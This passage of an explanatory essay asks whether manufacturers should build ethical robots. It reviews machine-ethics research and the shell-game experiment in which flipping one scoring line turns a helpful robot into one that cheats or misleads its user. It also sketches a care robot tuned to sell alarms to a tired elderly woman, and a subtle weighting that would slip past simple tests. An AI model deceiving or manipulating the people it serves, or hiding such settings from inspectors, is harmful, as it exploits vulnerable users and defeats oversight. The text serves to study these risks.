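# Should manufacturers build ethical robots if unethical settings can be exploited for profit?

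## What an ethical robot is and what its manufacturer decides

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that consider ethics in their own decisions. The field's main product is the ethical robot, which evaluates its possible actions against ethical rules or values and chooses accordingly. Most examples so far are laboratory prototypes. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether anyone should sell such a robot, partly because the company that writes the robot's ethics also has to make money from it.

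A care robot might work in the flat of an 82-year-old woman who lives alone, reminding her to take her pills and chatting with her in the evenings. After some months, its memory includes that she sleeps badly, is afraid of falling, and rarely turns down a suggestion late in the day. One evening she mentions that she felt dizzy in the bath. If the robot's software puts her interests first, it might suggest a rubber mat and offer to ring her daughter. If the software gives more weight to the manufacturer's revenue, the robot could wait until she is tired and then recommend the company's fall-alarm subscription in the voice she has got used to. The sales pitch would use only information that the robot also needs for the helpful conversation.

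A robot's ethics settings are the rules, weights or parameters that determine whose interests it serves and to what extent. An unethical setting makes the robot act against the people it deals with to benefit its maker, its owner or someone else. The roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) wrote in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that the better a robot's grasp of human weaknesses and preferences, "the greater is the scope for unscrupulous manufacturers".

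Some features of the woman's robot already exist. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that run on large trained models. Most are talking humanoids or tabletop machines, and physical help such as feeding is still rare. But designers give the robots a memory of earlier conversations and tailor what they say to the user's preferences. People seem to like the result. In one geriatric day-care unit, a robot's acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30 over a series of improvements that included a language model. The sales pitch is hypothetical, but a robot that people find easy to talk to would also be useful to a seller.

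### Four kinds of ethical machine

The usual way of sorting machines by their relation to ethics comes from *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the American philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because of its design, without representing ethics, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules or values and uses them to decide what to do, including when principles conflict.

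Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a crude explicit agent that they think engineers could probably build today, though they do not say that anyone should. It is a self-driving car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer, on the principle that the right act maximises total happiness. A full ethical agent, Moor's remaining category, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). The standard example is an adult human.

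The dispute concerns explicit agents. Formosa and Ryan point out that nobody objects to safe and reliable machines, and they set conscious robots aside as a distant prospect, if they are possible at all. Philosophers usually call an explicit agent an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine that does its own moral reasoning without real-time human input. The category's boundaries are a little vague. Formosa and Ryan admit that some machines fall between implicit and explicit, and Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, complain that Moor never defines a moral agent, so people can argue about whether an aircraft's autopilot is any sort of agent.

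Moor also noticed that implicit agents can have vices. His example is a computer that a virus has configured to send spam. A manufacturer could exploit the woman in the flat the same way, with a fixed instruction to play the alarm advertisement whenever she mentions falling. So exploitation does not require an explicit ethical agent, and people who worry about explicit agents have to show that ethical reasoning makes exploitation easier or worse.

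### Acceptable behaviour and ethical reasoning

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two properties that the word "ethical" can refer to. A machine is ethically aligned if it functions in a way that is ethically desirable or at least acceptable, which roughly means that it preserves the interests and values of the people with a stake in what it does. A machine has a capacity for ethical reasoning if it can process information to solve ethical problems. On this definition, it does not have to be conscious or understand what is at stake.

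Cash machines and driverless metro trains behave acceptably without reasoning about ethics, because their engineers did that reasoning beforehand. A machine that does reason about ethics can still act unacceptably, as people often do, if it relies on false information, badly chosen training examples or wrong principles.

A capacity for ethical reasoning becomes important only in situations that Cave and colleagues call morally complex, where ethicists cannot write a fully specific rule and designers cannot list all the cases in advance. They imagine a machine that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin once the level reaches a threshold. Inferring blood sugar this way is hard, but the ethical problem is trivial because the machine applies a single unambiguous rule. The ethical problem is harder for a robot that must decide whether reminding a patient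 to take her medicine is due care or undue paternalism, because the duty to protect her health conflicts with the duty to respect her choices.

The care robot's work gives mixed results on that test. Deciding whether to remind the woman a third time, after she has refused her pills twice, looks morally complex. A ban on advertising during conversations about her health looks like a plain rule that an implicit agent could follow. But even that rule can be hard to apply. A fall alarm might be good for her, so if the robot recommends one, somebody or something has to judge whether it is giving advice or making a sale.

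### How ethics gets into the machine

Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in the research literature up to 2020. Their survey builds on an older division of designs by method. In top-down designs, programmers write the rules or the moral theory in advance. Bottom-up designs learn from examples that experts or a crowd have judged right or wrong. Hybrids combine the two. One hybrid that Formosa and Ryan discuss, Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, codes the rules of war as constraints and adds a module that can make them stricter, but not looser, based on the results of the weapon's actions.

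*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent top-down example of an ethical setting. Its planner can consult several moral theories at once, and the paper leaves the choice of theories to whoever must approve the system before release, such as owners, regulators or the people it affects. The test case is an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some that he has no permission to take. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance each that only Hal or only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

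Score each death at −10, as the utilitarian theory in the example does. Stealing then has an expected value of

0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.10 × (−20) = −5.

Waiting out both hours leaves Hal a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of survival, so its expected value is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4, which is worse than that of stealing. If we score Carla's death at −30 and leave Hal's at −10, the value of stealing drops to −1.5 − 4.5 − 4 = −10, and Hal should wait. Changing only the weight given to Carla reverses the decision, with the same probabilities and method of calculation.

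The designer of a care robot sets a similar number when deciding how much weight to give the user's savings relative to the firm's revenue. In a system that learns from examples, this choice is harder to spot because the trainers make it when they decide which examples to collect and whose verdicts to treat as correct.

### What large trained models have changed

Much of the machine ethics literature assumes that engineers can read a robot's rules. Robots increasingly run on large language models and related models that also take in images. This has made ethics settings much easier to write but harder to inspect.

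Writing the rules is the easy part of building an ethical robot. In 2009 roboticists explained that they could not build in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes that remark. The team, at Google DeepMind, now puts rules of behaviour in ordinary language directly into the model's prompt, ahead of its task, and calls them a constitution. They also had models draft constitutions from pictures of hazardous scenes and from hospital injury reports. With the best of these, the model's verdicts on whether an action was desirable matched human verdicts 84.3% of the time. Sermanet and colleagues rightly count it as a strength that people can read and modify the rules, but a manufacturer with bad intentions can modify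 them too.

Reading the prompt does not reveal how the model itself reaches its decisions. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, stresses that large language models learn patterns from huge bodies of data, and that the explanations they give for a decision may not reflect the process that produced it. He concludes that evaluators should judge such systems by their observable behaviour. The prompt does not fully control that behaviour either. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, put four language models through 57,600 forced choices about whom a robot should help first, such as a distressed child or a distressed grandparent. They then checked whether the models' leanings varied between the United States, China, Japan and Mexico as people's do. Mostly they did not, and rewriting the prompt did not reliably fix this. Ng and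 Kasneci suspect that the model matters more than the wording. Newer models may do better.

A robot company that relies on a model it did not train inherits some settings from the model's developer. This can also happen within one firm. For conversational safety, the general-purpose robot model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) relies on the policies of the underlying Gemini model, which target content such as hate speech, sexual material and leaks of personal information. The safeguards added to care robots are often modest. Qiu and colleagues found that a common one is an instruction in the prompt, such as a ban on giving medical advice.

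A manufacturer in 2026 makes many decisions that its customers never see, including which model to use, whose interests to put first in the prompt, and what the robot remembers. To make some of these decisions visible, *Designing for Disagreement* (2026) proposes that assistive robots work from a menu of priority modes approved through a governance process, show people which mode is running, and let them contest it.

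### Who could make the settings unethical

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in the conference version of their paper, name three parties who could make a robot behave unethically toward the people around it. An unscrupulous manufacturer might build subtle unethical behaviour into the robot to exploit naive or vulnerable users for financial gain. A user or a support technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. An outside attacker might hack the robot and rewrite its rules.

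Engineers can partly protect an ethical robot from tampering by users, technicians and attackers. They can hard-code the ethics so that nobody can adjust them after the sale. They can also encrypt the rules, or have the robot check them against a secure server and switch off its explicit ethics if the check fails. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that this would stop the most determined hackers, who may steal the keys, but it would stop many people. They offer no technical way to stop the manufacturer itself from choosing unethical settings, and look to reputation and standards instead.

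The manufacturer has the right to control a robot's settings. Encryption keeps out people who lack the key, but the manufacturer issued the key, and hard-coding only fixes the rules the manufacturer wrote. If the company decides that a robot should sell its owner a fall alarm, it hasn't hacked anything, and the robot will pass every security check because it is running the software the company approved. Vanderelst and Winfield regard hacking as the gravest of the three dangers, with a fleet of driverless cars in mind. But the manufacturer seems more likely than a hacker to exploit the settings for profit, since it can put the same setting into every robot it ships and collect the proceeds openly.

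### Three positions

One position is that manufacturers have a duty to build explicit ethical agents, because robots' actions already have ethical consequences and it would be wrong to leave those consequences out of the robots' decisions. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, warned early of serious repercussions from neglecting these consequences, and Alan Winfield accepted a duty to try to build ethical robots in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013). By 2018 Winfield had changed his mind, as he explained in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. He and Vanderelst now argued that built-in ethics creates a danger of its own, which they illustrated with a small robot that went from helping a player in a shell game to cheating her after a change to one line of code. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial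 Moral Agents*, argue that manufacturers should make robots safe, leave moral decisions to people, and keep artificial moral agents off the market until someone gives better reasons for having them.

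## The case that building ethical robots is a duty

Winfield wrote on his blog in 2018 that because engineers can, at least in principle, build explicitly ethical machines, "it would appear to be unethical not to build ethical machines". He then explained why he had come to doubt this argument. In 2013, he had pointed out on Robohub that the alternative was to build amoral robots.

His sentence skips some steps. In full, the argument goes something like this:

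1. Robots will act in places where they can harm or help people.
2. In some of those places, a robot with explicit ethics would treat people better than a robot without it.
3. Engineers can build such a robot.
4. The cost, including any new risks, is not out of proportion to the benefit.
5. If someone can make a robot treat people better at a proportionate cost, it is wrong not to do so.
6. So it is wrong to leave explicit ethics out of robots that work in those places.

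Whether robots will work among people and whether engineers can give them explicit ethics are empirical questions. Premise 5 is a moral claim, and premises 2 and 4 are partly empirical and partly moral. Researchers can count how often a robot reminds a patient to take her pills, but that count can't settle whether more reminders amount to better treatment. Similarly, an accountant can price the software but has no special authority on what price would be too high.

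### The Andersons' programme

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have spent more than a decade trying to turn this argument into working software. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight writers answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins. The Andersons say there that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are inevitable, whether or not anyone gives them ethical constraints.

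Robots have moved into some care settings, but Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, reports that no ethical robot is in real-world use and expects none for some years. Designers mostly handle the ethics by ruling out unacceptable behaviour in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, object that this often restricts robots more than necessary. It also neglects the other half of ethics, which is doing good.

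The Andersons start from prima facie duties, which are binding unless another duty outweighs them, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to prevent a serious harm. Defenders of this approach have never given a general rule for deciding which duty takes priority, but they hold that the answer is often obvious in a particular case. So the Andersons collect cases on which ethicists agree and use a program to search for a rule that fits them all.

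The Andersons' first test concerned medicine. *Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, describes a robot that reminds a competent adult to take a drug and can notify an overseer, typically a doctor, if she does not. The robot has duties to secure the drug's benefit, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding her too often, or reporting her too soon, violates her autonomy. The program derived from the cases the principle that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

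The Andersons then put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the same two figures for the benefit. As time passes, the robot recalculates how well each option satisfies each duty. It reminds the patient once reminding scores better than staying quiet, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

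Suppose the 82-year-old woman refuses both a vitamin and a heart tablet that is now six hours late. The scores below are invented, but they follow the notation of the Andersons' later papers, in which a positive number means an action satisfies a duty and a negative number means it violates one.

| Option | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin: accept her refusal | 0 | −1 | +1 |
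| Vitamin: challenge it | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **Gain from challenging** | **0** | **+2** | **−2** |
| Heart tablet: accept her refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Heart tablet: challenge it | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Gain from challenging** | **+2** | **+2** | **−2** |

In this example, the robot challenges a patient's refusal if doing so gains at least 1 point on preventing harm or at least 3 points on doing good. The 3-point threshold represents a "severe" violation in the principle. The robot therefore accepts her refusal of the vitamin but challenges her about the heart tablet. The threshold of 3 protects her autonomy. Lowering it to 2 would make the robot challenge her about vitamins too, which would give a manufacturer that also sells vitamins a reason to lower it.

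Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, show how a program can find such thresholds. Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. The car should leave the driver in control when she moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, but take over when she drifts in and out of her lane with nothing ahead. The program starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as better than every other. It raises the thresholds until the rule excludes the wrong answers, and adds an alternative clause whenever the rule would otherwise exclude a right one.

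The rule derived from six driving cases has five alternative clauses, and it is easy to find a situation it handles badly. Suppose the driver leaves her lane to avoid hitting a child, and taking control would steer the car back. Taking control is better under one clause because it scores higher on staying in lane, but leaving her alone is better under another because it scores higher on preventing imminent harm, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The Andersons admit that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect more to refine the rule. But the method ensures consistency only with the cases the ethicists have supplied, and a home robot will encounter others.

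The Andersons tested some of the learned principles by putting 140 questions to ethicists, who agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of them, or about 88%. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, later ran the approach in a simulated robot and a physical one. This is decent evidence for premise 3, at least for robots with few possible actions. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because agreement among ethicists doesn't show that patients fare better. Showing that would require comparing the ethical robot with a well-designed ordinary one.

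### Where safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan argue for premise 2 with examples. They think that some machines should have explicit ethics and that others, like toasters, only need to be safe. Safety is not enough, they say, when a robot could allow harm by doing nothing, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with some other value. They also require that handing the judgement to a person be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

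A safe robot, built only to avoid causing harm, will not pull someone out of a river. To do that, a robot needs to predict how its actions would affect the person, as Winfield's laboratory robots do. As Winfield describes it, the robot simulates itself and those around it, testing about 30 possible next actions every half second. It scores the predicted outcomes from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous) and picks the action least dangerous for the person. In the experiment, a second robot stood in for the person and a marked danger zone for a hole in the ground. The ethical robot left its own path and intercepted the second robot in every run.

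This shows that robots can prevent harm, but not quite that they need ethical reasoning to do it. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, notes that programmers can make a machine with a narrow job helpful by giving it fixed rules. A robot whose only task is to throw a float to anyone who falls into a swimming pool would save lives without any ethical reasoning.

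Winfield's next experiment added a second stand-in, also heading for danger. The robot recalculated every half second, so it often switched between them, and in one run it lost both, although it could easily have reached one. Formosa and Ryan rightly say that greater capability will not eliminate every such conflict. A driverless car may have to hit someone, and a triage robot may have fewer doses than patients. Still, a robot that stuck to its first choice would have saved one of the stand-ins, and a coin toss would be enough when two people have equal claims. Ethical reasoning matters when there are grounds for preferring one person, as when one patient is much sicker. Even then, Rosas would rather have cars follow the law in a crash than work out the ethics themselves.

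The best argument for explicit ethics is that safety can conflict with other values. A robot designed only for safety might try to ensure that a patient always takes her medicine, even when she doesn't want to. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, imagines a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. Most people would think the robot should stop, even though it is perfectly safe.

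A designer who favors fixed rules could program the robot never to feed anyone who refuses. But some patients refuse because they are confused, and some refuse lunch and want it an hour later. Whether the robot needs explicit ethics depends on how well the designer can handle such cases by adding exceptions.

### When a fixed rule fails

According to Cave and colleagues, a machine needs ethical reasoning only when its environment is morally complex, meaning that nobody can write a complete rule or list the cases in advance. An environment can be complicated without being morally complex. An automated factory may have thousands of interacting processes, but if the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks in, a single rule is enough, even if the person is hard to detect.

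Competing duties are one source of moral complexity, as with the pills. Uncertainty is another, because the robot has to balance the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real emergency. Imagine that the care robot hears a thud from the bathroom. If missing a fall is 50 times as bad as making a needless emergency call, it should call whenever the probability *p* of a fall satisfies

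50*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. A designer can hard-code that. The trouble starts if the 50 has to vary. Perhaps the woman has begged the robot not to call again after the last crew broke down her door, or perhaps she has just started a drug that makes falls more dangerous. A designer can anticipate some of these changes, but probably not every combination.

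Sometimes the robot must also work out which moral considerations apply. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) gives a version of the medicine problem in which a resident snoozes the first reminder and acknowledges the second, but the robot detects that she has not taken the pill. One response may intrude on her autonomy, another respects it at some cost to her wellbeing, and a gentle follow-up reminder is meant to serve both. The right choice seems to depend on why she hasn't taken the pill, which the robot doesn't know. Another reminder helps her do what she wanted if she forgot, but she has already made her decision if she pressed the button to make the robot go away.

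Cave and colleagues conclude that ethical reasoning has to be a cost-effective way of improving a machine's behaviour compared with alternatives such as physical limits on what it can do. They find good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, but the risks could still outweigh them.

### The objection from moral disagreement

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins list the lack of a universally accepted moral theory among the difficulties for artificial moral agents. The Andersons reply that a robot with a limited job only needs answers to the cases that come up in that job, not a universal theory, and they expect ethicists to agree on most of those cases. They also think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. This seems plausible for pill reminders, since few people think a robot is entitled to bully a competent adult.

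Anderson and Anderson say that a machine should not make the decision when ethicists disagree about a case. They say their software can still help locate the dispute by showing whether the ethicists see different morally relevant features in the case, assign different degrees to the same features, or give the features different weights.

Formosa and Ryan argue instead that disagreement makes it harder to decide how to program a driverless car but gives no reason against building it. People constantly face hard choices on which others disagree, and they choose anyway. A driverless car that cannot avoid a crash will hit something, and there is no time to ask a person what to hit.

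These two replies conflict. The Andersons would not let a machine decide the contested crash cases that Formosa and Ryan use to show that it must. Anyone who accepts the Andersons' limit has to keep cars out of those situations, give them a fixed rule that some public body has approved, or allow an exception. The limit is easier to apply to a care robot, because it can usually call a nurse.

The Andersons' limit also narrows the range of uses for ethical robots in general. If ethicists can write the full rule, the robot can follow it. If they disagree about the cases, the robot should leave the decision to a person. That leaves matters where ethicists agree on each case but cannot state the rule. Reminding people to take medicine appears to be one of these, which may be why researchers keep returning to it.

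Agreement among ethicists would not necessarily satisfy everyone else. Cave and colleagues note that societies often settle disagreements well enough to act, through courts, votes and public consultations that people accept as legitimate. But they worry about "value imperialism", in which one group's values spread through a widely used machine, perhaps without anyone intending it. A manufacturer with odd views about autonomy affects every home that has its robot, while a nurse with such views affects only her own patients.

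So the objection limits the duty to areas where people agree or have a legitimate way to decide. It does not help a manufacturer that wants its robot to sell fall alarms to tired customers, because it is hard to think of a moral theory on which that counts as good care.

### From "we can" to "we must"

People can do many good things that they have no duty to do. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens has suggested that the billions needed to develop artificial moral agents might do more good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan respond that nobody requires other fields of research to prove they are the best use of money. This is a fair defence of being allowed to build ethical robots, but it doesn't establish a duty to build them. Formosa and Ryan conclude only that there are strong reasons to continue developing them responsibly.

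The Andersons think blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should fall on the people who designed and built it, since the machine cannot be morally responsible. If there is a duty to build ethical robots, this suggests that it belongs to the manufacturer. But suppose that explicit ethics adds £300 to the price of a £3,000 care robot, and that customers cannot tell in the shop which robots have it. A competitor that leaves it out can charge less and take most of the sales.

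When a rival sells a cheaper robot without ethical features, a firm's duty to include them depends on what they do. If they stop the robot from pestering patients or feeding them against their will, the rival's low price does not justify selling a robot without them. The firm can give its robot a simpler job or stay out of that market. If both robots are harmless and the ethical one would only do some extra good, such as noticing that its owner is lonely, the duty is much weaker for a firm that would lose its customers by adding the feature, because the feature helps nobody if nobody buys the robot.

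The industry as a whole has an interest in robots behaving well. The Andersons warn in Scientific American that people who suspect robots could behave unethically could reject autonomous robots altogether. But each firm benefits from public confidence whether or not it spends money on ethics, so each is tempted to leave the spending to others. A rule that binds every seller removes that temptation, and the state is best placed to impose one. Winfield, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, would go further if artificial moral agents ever became practical. He would want a public consultation first, and then stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

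Competition does not always favour the robot without ethics. Fossa considers forbidding driverless cars, building them with no moral sensitivity, or building them with some, and he prefers the last. He points out that a machine that froze whenever it met a moral question would lose much of its appeal, because an autonomous machine is meant to work without human intervention. A robot capable of ethical reasoning might therefore sell well against a cautious one that keeps stopping to ask for help, though it would have a harder time against a cheap one that ignores moral questions.

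### A duty to build ethical robots or to make robots ethical

The argument could support a duty to build ethical robots, which a company would violate by building nothing, or a conditional duty to ensure that any robot the company does build behaves acceptably. The conditional duty has wide support. Even as he turned against explicit ethics, Winfield insisted on his blog that engineers must design all robots to minimise ethical harms, which makes the robots implicit ethical agents. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* argues for an "urgent technical and moral imperative" to make robots' behaviour approximate what would be morally acceptable in people. Cave and colleagues think that every engineering discipline should presumably aim to make ethically acceptable machines, as far as possible.

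A company can meet the conditional duty without any machine ethics. It can build a simpler robot, leave the difficult decisions to a nurse, or make something else. A duty to build requires a further premise, that people will suffer without ethical robots. The woman in the flat, for example, may have nobody else to remind her about her heart tablet. The Andersons supply such a premise in Poulsen and colleagues. They say that there are too few people to do all the caring, and that it is ethically better to develop machines that can do it than not to, as long as we can ensure that the machines behave ethically.

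This is a serious argument that she should get care, but a government could provide that care by paying more carers, and it is not obvious why the obligation should fall on a robot company. "Ethically preferable" is also weaker than "obligatory".

The conditional duty can still require explicit ethics in some cases. If a manufacturer chooses to sell a robot for morally complex work, and no person will be available to make the judgements, the robot has to make them acceptably, and explicit ethics may be the only way to achieve that. Whether the manufacturer should then go ahead depends on premise 4, and the downsides considered must include what a dishonest company could do with the same abilities. That danger is one reason Winfield came to doubt the duty.

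## The case that built-in ethics creates a new danger

In a 2014 BBC radio interview, Justin Webb asked Alan Winfield whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. The answer was plainly yes, but Winfield admitted on Robohub two years later that he had not realised at the time how easy it would be. By then his colleague at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, Dieter Vanderelst, had devised an experiment in which changing one line of code turned a helpful robot into a cheat. The result bears on premise 4 of the argument for a duty, that the new risks of ethical robots are not out of proportion to the benefits.

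### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under a cup, shuffles it among other cups and takes bets on where it is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player who brings along a robot assistant called Walter, whose X-ray vision can find the ball. Walter points to the correct cup and stops her if she is about to choose the wrong one. To do that, its software has to predict what she will do, including that she will choose the cup it points to. It also needs some model of her preferences, such as her dislike of losing money.

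The laboratory version used two Naos, the small humanoid robots that the Andersons had also used. A red Nao stood in for the human player and a blue one was her assistant. Two marked spots on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena replaced the cups and served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. At the start of each trial, the experimenters told the blue robot which button was correct, but not the player, so her choice was effectively a guess. A correct press counted as a reward and a wrong one as a penalty.

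The blue robot had an Ethical Layer, which is software added to a robot's controller that proposes actions, predicts their outcomes and scores them against ethical rules. About once a second, it went through a loop:

1. It generated five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right-hand button, point to the left one, or point to the right-hand one.
2. It predicted the outcome of each. It first inferred which button the player was heading for from her direction of travel, and then extrapolated both robots' paths. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both robots would stop there, because both ran software to avoid collisions. If the action was pointing, it assumed that she would give up her own choice and go where it pointed.
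3. It evaluated the predicted end positions and chose the action with the highest score.

With the ethical rule in place, the blue robot did nothing when the player headed for the correct button. When she headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms to point out the correct one, and she changed course.

Vanderelst and Winfield then altered the line that scores the outcomes. Their "competitive" robot walked to the correct button itself, whatever the player did. It blocked her path if she chose correctly and let her lose if she chose wrongly. Their "aggressive" robot never tried to win. When the player was heading for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one, and she switched. When she was heading for the wrong button, it did nothing. The paper plots three runs of each condition.

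The competitive robot is the closer model for a company that wants money, because the aggressive robot's behaviour gains nothing for the robot or its creator, as Vanderelst and Winfield point out.

### One line of code

The score for an end position is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − t))),

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. The constant β, set to 10, controls how steeply the score rises with distance, and t, set to 0.25, is the distance at which it reaches one half. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used the same curve and explained that they had picked these values arbitrarily. Other values gave similar results.

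If a player ends up on the wrong button, d = 0 and the exponent is −10 × (0 − 0.25) = 2.5. Since exp(2.5) is about 12.2, her score is 1/13.2, or about 0.08. She would score 0.92 half a metre from the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away.

The software calculates one score for the player, q(human), and another for the blue robot, q(robot). A single line then determines which of them counts:

- ethical robot: q = q(human)
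- competitive robot: q = q(robot)
- aggressive robot: q = −q(human)

To see what the minus sign does, suppose the buttons are 1.5 metres apart and the blue robot waits midway between them. (These distances are invented.) The table gives the player's score for each action the robot could take.

| Robot's action | Player heading for the wrong button | Player heading for the correct button |
|---|---|---|
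| Do nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Point to the correct button | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | **0.08** |

The 0.92 assumes that the robot gets to the wrong button first and the player stops half a metre short of it.

The ethical robot takes the action with the highest number. If the player is heading for the wrong button, it points to the correct one. With the minus sign, −0.08 is higher than −1, so the aggressive robot takes the action with the lowest number in the table. If the player is heading for the correct button, it points to the wrong one. Both robots use the same predictions, including that she will go where the robot points. Some actions tie, and the formula does not choose between them, so in the experiment the robot stood still in those cases.

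The Ethical Layer enforces its choice only if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 0.2. Some margin is needed, according to the 2017 paper, because the scores are noisy and a robot would otherwise keep switching between actions that are about equally good. But under that paper's rule, the best action has to beat the next best by 0.2, which makes more sense. A comparison with the lowest score never holds the robot back in the shell game, because one of the two pointing actions always leads to a score of about 1 for the player and the other to about 0.08. The later paper may just describe the rule loosely.

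### A subtler setting

Vanderelst and Winfield expect a dishonest manufacturer to use behaviour "much more subtle" than anything they demonstrated. Their formula gives an idea of what that might look like. Suppose that the deciding line gives most of the weight to the player and some to the robot:

q = 0.7 × q(human) + 0.3 × q(robot).

With the same distances, if the player is heading for the wrong button, pointing to the correct one scores 0.998, while walking to the correct one and letting her lose scores 0.35. So the robot points to the correct button, as the ethical robot would.

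When she is heading for the correct button, the total score is also 0.998 if the robot does nothing. If the robot walks there first and blocks her, its own score rises from 0.993 to almost 1. Her score barely changes, because the formula measures her distance from the wrong button and she is still more than a metre away from it. The total is then about 1.000, which is higher than if the robot did nothing, so it blocks her.

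Nobody has run this version, and on real robots such a small difference could disappear in the noise. But a tester who checked only whether the robot rescues players from bad choices would pass the robot. The example also shows that a score can measure someone's interests poorly even before anyone corrupts it, since a player blocked just short of the correct button has won nothing, yet the formula scores her as well off.

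### Why the ethics sits in one place

Vanderelst and Winfield had a good reason for putting the ethics in a separate layer. They explained in their 2017 paper that engineers can then check the ethics independently of the rest of the controller, and that the layer can act as a fail-safe by examining each action before the robot carries it out. They note that people most likely use the same mental processes for ethical decisions as for other decisions.

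That paper's robot followed a version of Asimov's laws, which put human safety before obedience and obedience before the robot's own safety. A short formula produced this ranking. If an action would leave the human with a safety score of 0.75 or less, the action's value was that score. Otherwise, its value was the robot's own safety score minus 0.75, plus 1 for obeying an order or minus 1 for disobeying it.

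Suppose the human is safe and orders the robot to walk to a dangerous spot. Obeying is worth 0.08 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.33, and going somewhere safe instead is worth 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75. The robot therefore obeys, as it did in the experiment. Swapping the plus and minus for obedience would make the robot refuse every order except when the human is in danger.

This arrangement puts the robot's priorities in a few lines, which makes them easy for an inspector to check and equally easy for someone else to change.

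### What the experiment does not show

Vanderelst and Winfield rightly call their result "hardly surprising", since a program that can rank outcomes from best to worst for someone can also rank them from worst to best. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows how little else has to change when the ranking is reversed.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how people would respond. The experimenters had programmed the red robot to go wherever the blue one pointed, and had programmed the blue robot to assume that the red robot would do so, so its prediction could hardly fail. A person who lost two rounds after following the robot's advice would probably start to ignore it. An aggressive robot would have to give good advice much of the time to keep the person's trust, which is harder than flipping a sign in the code.

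A more serious gap is that Vanderelst and Winfield did not test a robot without an Ethical Layer. Such a robot could also cheat at this game if someone told it which button was correct. If instructed to walk to the correct button, it would behave like the competitive robot, which ignores the player's choice. It could also be instructed always to point to the wrong button, which would make the player lose every round, as the aggressive robot does. Neither instruction requires the robot to predict what the player will do.

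The experiment shows that an ethical robot is easy to convert into an unethical one, though other designs might be harder to convert than the one tested, which had all its priorities in a single formula. It does not show that the ethics made the robot more dangerous than an ordinary one with the same information. To support that claim, Vanderelst and Winfield argue separately that ethical robots will need to understand people better than earlier robots did, and that this understanding can serve any purpose. Their argument seems plausible for the care robot, whose sales pitch works best if the robot can tell when the woman is tired, but the shell game is too simple to test it.

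Easy conversion also matters more to a hacker than to a manufacturer. A hacker with ten minutes inside a robot's software would much rather change one line than write a new program. A manufacturer employs programmers and can take a year, so having to write a few hundred extra lines would hardly deter it from making a robot that sells fall alarms to tired people.

### Three risks and the proposed remedies

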